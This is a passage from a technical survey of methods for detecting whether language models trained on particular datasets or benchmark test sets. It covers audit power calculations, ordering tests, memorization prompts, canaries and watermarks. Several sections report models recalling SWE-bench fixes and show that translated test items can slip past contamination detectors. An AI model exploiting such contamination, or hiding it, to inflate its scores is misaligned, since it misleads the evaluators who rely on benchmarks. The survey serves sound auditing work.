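The method also needs a lot of text to train the generator. Zarzecki and colleagues tried it on four Pythia models with 2,000 texts, about the size of a benchmark, from each of four parts of the Pile. The text-only classifier could already separate real from generated endings with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. The procedure missed all 16 cases of real training and wrongly flagged unseen Hacker News posts on all four models. It was right in 12 of 32 cases, whereas a test that never flagged anything would have been right in 16. The generated endings were 128 tokens long, which may partly explain the poor results, since Zhao and colleagues had found that short sequences work better.

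Zarzecki and colleagues then used the generated texts that Zhao and colleagues had released, from a generator trained on nearly all of each part. With these texts, the test no longer gave any false positives, and it detected seven of the 16 cases of training. So this method may work for a large archive but probably not for a benchmark of a thousand questions.

### How many items an audit needs

A test that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. The chance that a test detects contamination of a given size is called its power. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how it depends on the size of the benchmark, the fraction $a$ of its items that the model trained on, and the quality of the score. They measure quality by the score's efficacy:

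$$e=\frac{\left|\text{mean score of seen items}-\text{mean score of unseen items}\right|}{\text{standard deviation among unseen items}}$$

If the model saw a fraction $a$ of the items, the average over the whole benchmark moves by $a e$ standard deviations. The average of $m$ items has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, so the move amounts to $a e\sqrt{m}$ standard errors. As in the calculation for the OLMo pairs, an 80% chance of detection with 5% false alarms takes a move of 1.645 + 0.841 = 2.486 standard errors. Solving for $m$ gives

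$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{a e}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model saw a tenth of the items and the efficacy is 0.3. If the scores follow normal distributions, that efficacy corresponds to an AUC of 0.58, which is the average for the unsupervised tests on OLMo-Detect. The audit then needs $(2.486/0.03)^2$, or about 6,900 items. Halving either the fraction or the efficacy would quadruple this number.

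Few benchmarks are that large. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems. Turning the formula around gives the smallest fraction that an audit of that size would detect 80% of the time:

$$a_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{0.3\times\sqrt{1319}}\approx 0.23$$

So the model would have to have seen about 23% of the problems, or about 300. If it had seen 10%, the test would fail to detect it about 71% of the time.

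These figures assume that the tester knows the average score of unseen items. Estimating it from $n_0$ clean items adds noise, and $m$ in the formula becomes $1/(1/m+1/n_0)$. This value is always smaller than $n_0$, so testing more suspect items cannot make up for having only 250 clean ones. For a benchmark of 1,319 items, the smallest detectable fractions are as follows.

| Efficacy | AUC, if scores are normal | Clean average known | 1,319 clean items | 250 clean items |
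|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 68% | 97% | not detectable |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 23% | 32% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 14% | 19% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 7% | 10% | 17% |

A cleverer test can only do so much. Shihab and colleagues prove that no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can have power above

$$0.05+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1+a^2\rho^2)^m-1}$$

where $\rho$ is the efficacy of the best score that anyone could compute from what the tester measures. With $\rho$ at 0.3 and a tenth of the items seen, no test of 100 items can have more than about 20% power.

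Efficacy also depends on how the items appeared in training. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on four copies each of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Compared with a matched run without the questions, exact copies widened the gap between seen and unseen items by 1.01 standard deviations. Paraphrases widened it by 0.70 and copies with shuffled words by 0.44, while training on the answers alone had no measurable effect. By the formula, detecting paraphrases would take about twice as many items as detecting exact copies.

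#### Where the formula fails

Shihab and colleagues also tested whether the prescribed number of items gives 80% power. They split news or Wikipedia text at random, trained small models further on one half, and built audit sets in which 20% of the texts had been seen in training. Because the models had trained on four copies of each text, efficacies were high and the formula gave only 14 to 72 items. In all nine experiments that passed their validity checks, power was below 80%, ranging from 1% to 74%. Audits typically needed about 1.7 times as many items as the formula gave.

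They suspect that the normal approximation breaks down in such small samples and that their significance test was stricter than its nominal 5%, but they did not test these explanations separately. The approximation should improve with more items. In the SQuAD experiment, they tried only sizes that doubled each time, and 256 to 512 items were enough where the formula gave 208 to 371. Nobody has checked the formula at several thousand items, so 6,900 is best treated as a rough minimum.

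Their remedy is to simulate the audit before running it. The tester takes scores from known seen and unseen items, draws many artificial audit sets of different sizes from them, and runs the actual significance test on each. The tester then tries the smallest size that reliably gives 80% power on a separate batch of scores, and raises it by half or doubles it if the power falls short. In eight of the nine experiments, this gave a power of 79% to 92%. In the ninth, the procedure produced no recommended size, while the formula gave a size of 22 items, which would have had 1% power.

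The validity checks matter as much as the sample size. A blind classifier must not be able to tell the groups apart. Several passages from one document count as one item, a rule that would apply to the blog posts that produced false accusations above.

#### When an audit finds nothing

"No evidence of contamination" can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the audit was too weak to detect contamination, as happened in many of the 335 audits by Zarzecki and colleagues. To make the result informative, an auditor would have to add something like "this audit had an 80% chance of detecting contamination of 23% or more". That requires an estimate of the efficacy, which requires items that the model is known to have seen. Outsiders rarely have these for a commercial model, but they can still report a range, as in the table above, and let readers decide which efficacy is plausible.

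A positive result does not show how much of the collection the developer used. Shihab and colleagues derive a lower bound on this fraction with almost no assumptions about the scores, but certifying even 10% to 20% would take 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimate the fraction directly, using generated images for comparison. Their average error on one model was about six percentage points, but they tested only image generators.

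### Testing that a dataset was not used

A developer accused of using an archive, or a bank checking whether a model is free of restricted data, needs evidence that the data was not used. Dataset inference assumes that the developer did not use the data and looks for evidence against that assumption, so it can never confirm it. In March 2026, Shetty and colleagues at JPMorgan proposed a test called PRISM, which instead assumes that the developer did use the data.

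PRISM relies on the order in which models rank documents by difficulty. Two models that have never seen a set of documents tend to find the same ones hard. Training on the set disturbs this order, because the hardest documents become much easier. The test compares three models:

- the target, whose training is in question;
- a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset, usually because it is older than the dataset;
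- a distilled reference, which is a copy of the reference fine-tuned on the dataset while also learning to imitate the target's token probabilities.

The distilled reference stands in for the target as it would be if it had trained on the dataset. The tester scores every document under each model with Min-K%++ and computes Spearman's rank correlation $r$, which is 1 when two models rank the documents identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The test statistic is

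$$\Delta=r(\text{reference},\text{target})-r(\text{distilled reference},\text{target})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the target ranks the documents more like the model that was not trained on them. The tester then redraws the documents at random 10,000 times and recomputes $\Delta$ each time. If $\Delta$ is zero or less in fewer than about 5% of the draws, the tester concludes that the developer did not use the dataset.

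On the medical abstracts, the original 410-million-parameter Pythia model had a correlation of 0.84 with the reference and 0.42 with the distilled reference. After Shetty and colleagues trained it further on 6 billion tokens that included the abstracts, its correlation with the reference fell to 0.33 and its correlation with the distilled reference rose to 0.59.

PRISM correctly ruled out training on all eight datasets for each of four Pythia models that had received no further training. It never ruled out training for the model that had been further trained on all eight. In a harder trial, Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on documents from the same eight sources that they had left out of the further training. PRISM correctly ruled out training on seven of these eight sets and was inconclusive on the medical abstracts. Results were stable down to about 150 documents.

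However, the 5% threshold does not limit wrongful clearances to 5%, because $\Delta$ can be positive even when the target has trained on the data. For the model that had trained on all eight datasets, $\Delta$ was positive on five of them, and only the small number of documents kept those results from being significant. On the arXiv papers, the correlations were 0.447 and 0.393, with a p-value of 0.113. With the same correlations and twice as many papers, the p-value would have been about 0.04, and PRISM would have wrongly cleared the model.

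The choice of reference model matters too. With references of 70 and 160 million parameters, PRISM wrongly cleared the trained model in six of eight trials. How strongly the distilled reference imitates the target also matters. Shetty and colleagues chose the smallest weight on imitation that avoided wrongful clearances on Wikipedia text, where they knew the right answer. An auditor would have to assume that the same setting works for a commercial model.

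All the evidence about wrongful clearances comes from this one small model. PRISM also needs the target's probabilities for the whole vocabulary and a capable reference model older than the dataset. The second requirement rules out most old archives. PRISM assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it, so it offers no assurance that the developer didn't use a tenth of it.

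## Tests for benchmark contamination

Outsiders have built contamination tests on each of three features of a benchmark: its fixed wording, the published order of its items, and answers that anyone can score. Developers can use a simpler method, searching their own training data for the benchmark's text.

### Searching the training data

Researchers usually search for n-grams that occur in both the benchmark and the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did this for a family of open models, most of them trained on 22 trillion tokens.

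1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if it has one, a passage.
2. Look in every training document for any run of eight tokens from a question.
3. When one turns up, extend the match token by token to see how far it goes.
4. Score the overlap. Rare n-grams count for more, and short items have to match more closely.
5. Delete the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

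Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "A ferry carries 48 passengers on each crossing and makes 6 crossings a day. How many passengers does it carry in a week?" A web page copies the question and its answer, 2,016. The program matches the run "a ferry carries 48 passengers on each crossing", extends the match to all 23 words of the question, and deletes the page. Another page contains a paraphrase: "A boat sails six times daily with 48 people aboard. What is its weekly total?" The answer is the same, but the paraphrase shares no run longer than one word with the original, so the program never scores the page.

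The K2 Team acknowledges that the search misses paraphrases and translations. The search found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and most matches were near-exact copies. The share of documents with a match never exceeded 0.026% in any dataset, but benchmarks are also small. The 5,218 matches with GSM8K's test set average about four for each of its 1,319 problems. Roughly ten trillion of the pre-training tokens are synthetic. The team lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way for benchmark items to enter the training data, and such data is likely to contain rewritten items that the search cannot find.

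The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. Anyone running a different benchmark on these models would have to search the published data again.

### Shuffling the benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in other orders. If the items have no natural order, a higher probability for the published order is evidence that the model was trained on the file, since it may have learned there which item follows which.

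The basic test joins all the items in their published order and computes the log-likelihood of the result. It then does the same for $m$ random shuffles. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a higher log-likelihood than the published order}}{m+1}$$

If two of 99 shuffles score higher than the published order, $p$ is 3/100, or 0.03. If none does, $p$ is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles can give.

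Reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into blocks, usually 50, and shuffle the items within each block. For each block, they take the log-likelihood of the published order and subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is greater than zero. This can produce tiny p-values from a few dozen shuffles per block, but the p-values are only approximately valid.

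Unlike most tests in this report, the order test has a false-positive rate that an outsider can guarantee. If the benchmark's maker shuffled the items before publishing them, the test meets both conditions of the ranking test described earlier, because the order was chosen at random and hardly anyone writes about the order of a test file. Otherwise, the order affects only copies of the file, and training on those is also contamination.

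To see how little contamination the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens with ten test sets mixed in. The three sets inserted once had p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. The other seven, inserted at least ten times, all had p-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, they detected about half of the sets inserted two to four times.

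They then tested four public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. This is borderline, because with 31 results a p-value has to be below about 0.0016 to be significant at the 5% level.

The guarantee fails if the published order was not random. For example, 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files gave positive results for models that could not have trained on them. The test also cannot detect contamination if the developer shuffled the items or made each one a separate training example. It requires access to token probabilities.

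### Asking the model to remember

*Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests for contamination by giving a model the start of a benchmark item and asking for the rest. Anyone who can prompt the model can do this.

1. Draw ten items at random from one split of the benchmark, such as the test set.
2. Tell the model the name of the benchmark and the split, show it the first part of an item, and ask it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset.
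3. Have GPT-4 compare each completion with the real ending.
4. Report contamination if at least one completion is an exact match or at least two are near-exact.

An alternative rule is to repeat the second step without naming the benchmark, and to infer contamination if the completions are significantly closer to the real endings when the prompt includes the name.

GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts 92% to 100% of the time. But the experts also judged from the model's completions, so this agreement does not show how often the test is right about the training data. Golchin and Surdeanu provided stronger evidence by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on three datasets, all of which the test detected.

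One of their own examples shows how a false positive could arise. In an item from WNLI, a benchmark about what pronouns refer to, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the text continues, "It waited at the top." GPT-4 supplied the exact ending, "The cat waited at the top", when the prompt named WNLI, but not otherwise. The ending only replaces "it" with "the cat", so a model that knows how WNLI items are built could produce the ending without having seen this item.

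Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) uses multiple-choice questions instead. The model answers with a single letter, which avoids the filters that stop some models from reciting copyrighted text. GPT-4 first rewrites each dataset item several times, replacing some words with synonyms. The tested model is then given the original, three rewritten versions and "none of these", and has to pick the one that appears in the dataset. In one question, the original describes a hotel chain "revamping" two hotels, and two of the rewritten versions use "renovate" and "modernize" instead.

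Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the testers first run a quiz that contains only rewritten versions. They then place the originals in a position that the model picked less than a fifth of the time. If several positions qualify, they run the quiz once for each and keep the best result. The share of originals the model picks, $p_o$, is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for $p_e$, the share of questions on which the model picked that position when no original was there:

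$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose the model picks B for 12 of 100 items in the first quiz, and for 56 of 100 items when B holds the original. The upper estimate is 56%, and the lower estimate is $(0.56-0.12)/0.88 = 50\%$.

This corrects for position but not for style. Zhao and colleagues found that a small classifier can tell GPT-4's paraphrases from human writing almost perfectly, so a model might pick the original simply because it reads more naturally. A control quiz on items published after the model's training would show how often this happens. A similar quiz did no better than guessing on OLMo-Detect.

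#### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular coding benchmark in February 2026, partly because of this kind of memory, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a model must fix a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the fix.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, real fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash this way, and each recalled exact details of at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the task's description and the corrected lines of code. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. Because GPT-5's prompts could have leaked the answer, a separate model checked the strongest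 cases for leaks.

OpenAI gives examples but does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model memorized. The projects are also public, so a model could have learned a fix from a project's code history without being trained on the benchmark. Where the model learned the fix makes little difference to the score, but it matters if someone accuses the developer of training on the benchmark.

There was also evidence that exposure had raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One had hidden tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the Django project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Unfair tasks can serve as an accidental contamination test, because a model that passes them was probably trained on information that the task left out.

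However, such tasks also lower the scores of models that don't remember the fix. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination using the same method. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken too.

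### Comparing scores on new versions of the items

A benchmark's users may care less about what the model was trained on than about whether its score is too high. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) tests directly for an inflated score, and defines contamination as a score that does not carry over to similar questions. The rest of this report uses a different definition, under which training on the benchmark counts as contamination even if it does not raise the score.

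ConStat needs only the models' scores.

1. Make or choose a second benchmark. It can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new questions of the same kind, or an existing benchmark for the same skill.
2. Run about 20 other models on both benchmarks and fit a curve that predicts the score on the original from the score on the second one. The curve corrects for any difference in difficulty.
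3. Run the suspect model on both, and subtract the score that the curve predicts from its actual score on the original.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn models and questions to find out how often a gap that large would arise by chance.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, so contamination accounts for an estimated 35 percentage points.

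Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on small models they had fine-tuned on benchmark items. Comparing with reworded items detected 89% of the models that had trained on the original wording, and comparing with new questions detected 98% of the contaminated models. The best competing tests reached 85% and 71%, even with thresholds tuned on items known to be clean.

The result is relative to the other models. If all 20 had trained on the benchmark as heavily as the suspect, the curve would include the effect and the test would find nothing. A gap can also arise without contamination, especially when the second benchmark is an existing one, because models differ in how well they handle particular formats.

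### Adding examples from the same benchmark

*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, a method from NVIDIA that relies on language models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. If a model has never seen a benchmark, showing it one item usually helps it predict another, because the first reveals the format and vocabulary. A model that already knows the benchmark gains little from this, and the extra text may interfere with its recall of what it has memorised. CoDeC computes the average log-likelihood of each item alone and again after another item from the same dataset. The score is the percentage of items that the model predicts worse with the added example.

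Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some very varied ones reach 60%, because a random example from them does little to help any model. They therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, against 75.7% for the plain loss. But the unseen datasets were mostly newer benchmarks, news and websites, so they differed from the training datasets in many ways besides membership. Results from the training of OLMo 7B suggest that CoDeC mainly measures familiarity with a kind of text. The scores had nearly reached their final values after 10,000 of 477,000 training steps, when the model had processed only about 2% of its training text. At that point, the model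 had probably not yet been trained on most of the documents behind the high scores.

Zawalski and colleagues partly accept this reading. After they fine-tuned a model on some of MMLU's questions, its contamination score was also high on questions it had not seen. They conclude that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, and they count training on closely related data as contamination too. That definition is reasonable for judging whether a benchmark score reflects general ability, but contamination in this sense doesn't show that a developer trained on the test set.

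### How the tests did in 335 audits

In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues compared CoDeC with the two forms of dataset inference from the previous section, one using real comparison texts and the other generated ones. They ran 335 audits on 25 models for which they knew the right answer or had good reason to believe they knew it. Only 201 results (60%) were correct. The table gives the number of correct results in each setting.

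| Data and models | Dataset inference | With generated comparison texts | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts of the Pile, Pythia models | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, OLMo 2 models | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical exam questions, medical models | 18 of 28 | – | 11 of 28 |
| Polish post-training data, Polish models | 47 of 66 | – | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

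The numbers overstate how well some of the tests work. OLMo 2 had trained on only one of the six benchmark splits, so a test that never flagged anything would have been right 15 times out of 18. On the other hand, CoDeC's inconclusive results count as errors.

Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where members and non-members come from a random split, although it missed the Common Crawl web pages on all four models. Its errors on the OLMo 2 models were the false positives on MMLU and DROP described earlier. It missed one exam's training questions on all seven medical models and another's on three, but never flagged the held-out questions. On the Polish models, where it had only 1,150 to 1,600 examples, it missed two sets of fine-tuning data every time. It also flagged a third set on base models that had not yet trained on it.

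The version with generated comparison texts again had too little text to train its generator. It did well on the benchmarks almost entirely because it flagged nothing.

CoDeC gave high scores to both held-out and training texts from all four parts of the Pile on every model. On GSM8K, it flagged the training split for only one of three OLMo 2 models and the unseen test split for two. On average, pre-training sources scored highest and evaluation-only benchmarks lowest. But a benchmark auditor needs to know whether a model trained on GSM8K's test split or only on its training split, which is legitimate.

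Zarzecki and colleagues also ran dataset inference and CoDeC on Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose training data is not public. Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K's training split, and its CoDeC scores were lower too. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split. The comparison between families is some evidence for this, but dataset inference had repeatedly missed real training on the medical and Polish data.

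They used default settings throughout. Careful tuning might have improved the results, but an auditor with no labelled members would have no data to tune on.

### Translated items and reinforcement learning

Translation removes the shared wording that n-gram searches and most other tests rely on. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English. All four improved, with Mistral 7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%.

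Min-K%++ did not detect this when run on the English questions, with AUCs of 0.33 to 0.44. TS-Guessing shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one, and checks whether the model can reproduce the original positions or the hidden text. It gave a clear signal on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none on the others.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format. The comparison models received no Arabic questions, and Gemma 3 1B started at 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning a second group on translations of other questions would have separated the effects of practice and exposure.

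Abbas and colleagues propose asking each question in English, Arabic and French and measuring how often the model gives the same answer in all three. For Qwen, this rate rose from 9% without exposure to 80% when the training data included half of the translated questions. But a model that understands all three languages well would also answer consistently, and Mistral's consistency barely changed despite its large gain. Abbas and colleagues present the measure as a warning sign, not proof.

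Loss-based tests may miss contamination in reasoning models, because reinforcement learning may never directly lower the loss on a question's text. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites earlier findings that modern post-training can make contamination harder to detect, and notes that researchers have begun to build detectors specifically for contamination during reinforcement learning. ConStat needs only a model's answers, so it can be run on reasoning models, but it would miss any gain that carries over to the second benchmark.

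Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the evidence of contamination. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on data that included the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, then fine-tuned them on its separate training set. In models pre-trained on more than ten copies of the test set, fine-tuning raised the loss on that set. These models had partly forgotten the test solutions, so a loss-based test would have had more difficulty detecting the contamination.

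### Whether exposure raises the score

Training on a benchmark does not always inflate the score. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. A single copy lowered the loss on the test set below the level they extrapolated for unlimited training on clean data. But models trained with up to about ten copies solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

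This is probably because solving a MATH problem from memory means reciting a long solution without a serious slip. Predicting each token slightly better lowers the loss immediately but isn't enough to get the model through the whole solution. Random sampling makes slips more likely. When the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

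Their models were trained on a much higher concentration of test questions than a commercial model would be. One copy of the test set has about 1.4 million tokens, which is 0.02% of the largest model's training data. In K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens, the same copy's share would be about 3,000 times smaller. A single copy may therefore affect a large model's loss much less.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared. Such small models could not solve competition problems by reasoning, so they failed when they could not recite a solution. A more capable model might learn something from the solutions that it could use on other problems.

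Singh's experiment shows that gains can survive rewording. He wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with a meaningless key and four possible values. A private table determines the correct value, which cannot be inferred from the task, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess. For each model and programming language, Singh trained one version on the answers to half of the tasks and another on the answers to the other half. He could then compare the two versions on the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks would not affect the comparison.

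| Model and language | Correct without exposure | Correct with exposure | Gain in points | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Restructured tasks rename the data or functions but keep the same logic. The gains show that exposure raised scores, but their size depends on the set-up, so nobody could use them to correct a published score. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, and Singh ran the models with the trained changes scaled down to 28–44% of full strength.

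In Singh's experiment, the average gain was 6.3 points on both the original and the reworded tasks, so ConStat would have found almost no gap between them. The gains survived rewording because the models had to remember only a short answer attached to a key, and the key stayed the same. Newly written tasks would have revealed the inflation, because the models had never seen their answers. Multiple-choice benchmarks may be closer to this case than to MATH, since a model can remember which answer belongs to a question without reciting anything long. If so, comparing the original questions with reworded ones would miss much of the inflation.

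## Planted strings, watermarks and verbatim recall

In Singh's experiment, only training on the randomly assigned answers could raise a score above chance. An author can create the same situation by adding something random to a document before publishing it. A model trained without the document could only match chance on the random part, so nobody has to estimate how such a model would have behaved. That estimate is also largely unnecessary when a model recites long passages word for word.

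### Planted strings

A canary is a random string that an author plants in a document to test models for it later. The test ranks the planted string among all the strings the author might have planted instead. This ranking gives a limit on false positives, which an earlier section used without proof.

Suppose the author draws a string $s$ at random from $N$ equally likely alternatives, and the model does not depend on the draw. Define a string's rank as the number of alternatives, including itself, on which the model's loss is at least as low. Then

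$$\Pr[\text{rank}(s)\le k]\le\frac{k}{N}$$

This can be proved by sorting the alternatives by their loss under any one model. At most $k$ of them can have a rank of $k$ or better, and ties only reduce that number. Since the draw is independent of the model, $s$ is equally likely to be any of the $N$ strings, so it has a rank of $k$ or better with probability at most $k/N$. The same limit holds for every model that training could have produced, and therefore on average over training runs. A model may happen to have a very low loss on one string, but this leads to a false accusation only if the author drew that string.

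Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier, such as 456-844-200, to each article. There are a billion possible identifiers, too many to test, so the publisher could compute the model's loss on the real one and 9,999 others drawn in the same way. If the real identifier has the fourth-lowest loss, the p-value is 4 in 10,000. Many models probably have a low loss on 123-456-789, but this doesn't invalidate the test, because the publisher was no more likely to draw that number than any other.

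The publisher has to choose between one identifier per article and one for the whole archive. With one per article, each article needs its own test, so false flags add up across the archive. A shared identifier needs only one test and occurs far more often in the training data, but it cannot show which articles the developer used.

The limit holds only if the draw was random. A publisher that chose its identifier after testing the model could pick one with a low loss, so it needs a dated record of the draw that others can check. The draw must also leave the rest of the training data unchanged. This was the problem with Harry Potter's name, which appears all over the web. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the string in a page's HTML code, where a crawler collects it but readers never see it and so have no reason to quote it. If another site copies the page with its code, a model could learn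 the string from the copy. The test would then correctly show that the model was trained on the article, but not where the developer got it.

Some benchmark makers also use canaries. Every task file in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, contains the same random identifier and a request to keep the file out of training data. A developer can search for the identifier and delete the files that contain it, and an outsider can test whether a model predicts the identifier better than other random ones. But people have quoted the identifier elsewhere on the web, so a model may predict it well without having trained on the benchmark. And if someone copies the questions without the identifier, a developer can delete every marked file and still train on the questions.

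#### How often a string must occur

The $k/N$ limit controls false positives but does not guarantee that the test will detect anything. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) estimated how many times a string must be repeated for detection, using strings that had entered a model's training data by accident. These were hashes, random-looking strings of letters and digits computed from files, which often appear in Stack Exchange posts. Wei and colleagues looked up how often common hashes occurred in the public training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same length.

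Detection was reliable above about 90 occurrences, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Longer hashes were much easier to detect, because averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. Some 128-character hashes that occurred only 12 times were more than ten standard deviations from the random strings, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. Two long hashes gave weak results despite occurring many times, because most of the occurrences were in a single document.

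In separate experiments on small models, Wei and colleagues found that planted strings became harder to detect as the training set grew, but that increasing model size offset most of this effect.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, chose a harder target, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens. They used another language model to write the trap passages and inserted each one into a single public-domain book between one and 1,000 times. The target model trained on each book twice. The table gives the AUC for telling planted traps from similar unused ones, using the target model's loss divided by a reference model's loss.

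| Length of trap | Once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best result is too weak to support most accusations. On average, a quarter of the unused traps rank ahead of a planted one, so a test that requires a place in the top 1% would often miss it. The traps also take up a lot of space, since a thousand copies of a 100-token passage come to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the experiment. Unusual wording made long traps easier to detect, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

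BLOOM probably gave better results because it has over 100 times as many parameters and trained on about an eighth as much text. Its hashes were also spread over many documents. Canaries therefore work much better for a newspaper, which can hide a long string in thousands of pages, than for a novelist with one book.

A developer can also remove canaries, deliberately or by accident, when it deletes repeated passages from its data. Meeus and colleagues reply that most developers remove only duplicate documents, because searching for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of a canary, which a search for exact repeats would miss.

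Most of these tests need the model's token probabilities. The test in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) needed only a list of the model's most likely next tokens. It detected a random secret response that the models had learned from changes to less than 0.005% of their training tokens.

### Watermarked training text

A watermark spreads the random choice over the whole text instead of concentrating it in one string. A language model has to write or rewrite the text. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the preceding few tokens and a secret key to select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the tokens in it slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

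If the green list always contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, unmarked text should contain about that share of green tokens. The p-value for $G$ green tokens out of $N$ is

$$p=\Pr[X\ge G],\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(N,\gamma)$$

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text with 65 green tokens out of 100 when half the vocabulary is green. About two in a thousand unwatermarked texts would have at least that many by chance.

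This count detects a watermark in a text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a model's predictions to test whether the model trained on marked text. The test runs marked text through the model and checks at each position whether the predicted next token is green. If the model never trained on marked text, its predictions should be unrelated to the key. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, 10,000 predictions from such a model should include about 2,500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 43. The probability of 2,700 or more would be about two in a million, although 2,700 is only 27% of the predictions.

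The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent of each other and of the marked text in the prompt. This assumption can fail because models often repeat phrases from their prompts, and phrases repeated from a watermarked prompt contain more green tokens than chance would produce. In one of Sander and colleagues' checks, models that had never trained on marked text had an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. To prevent this, they count each combination of tokens only once and skip any whose preceding tokens have already appeared in the prompt. The average p-value then rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

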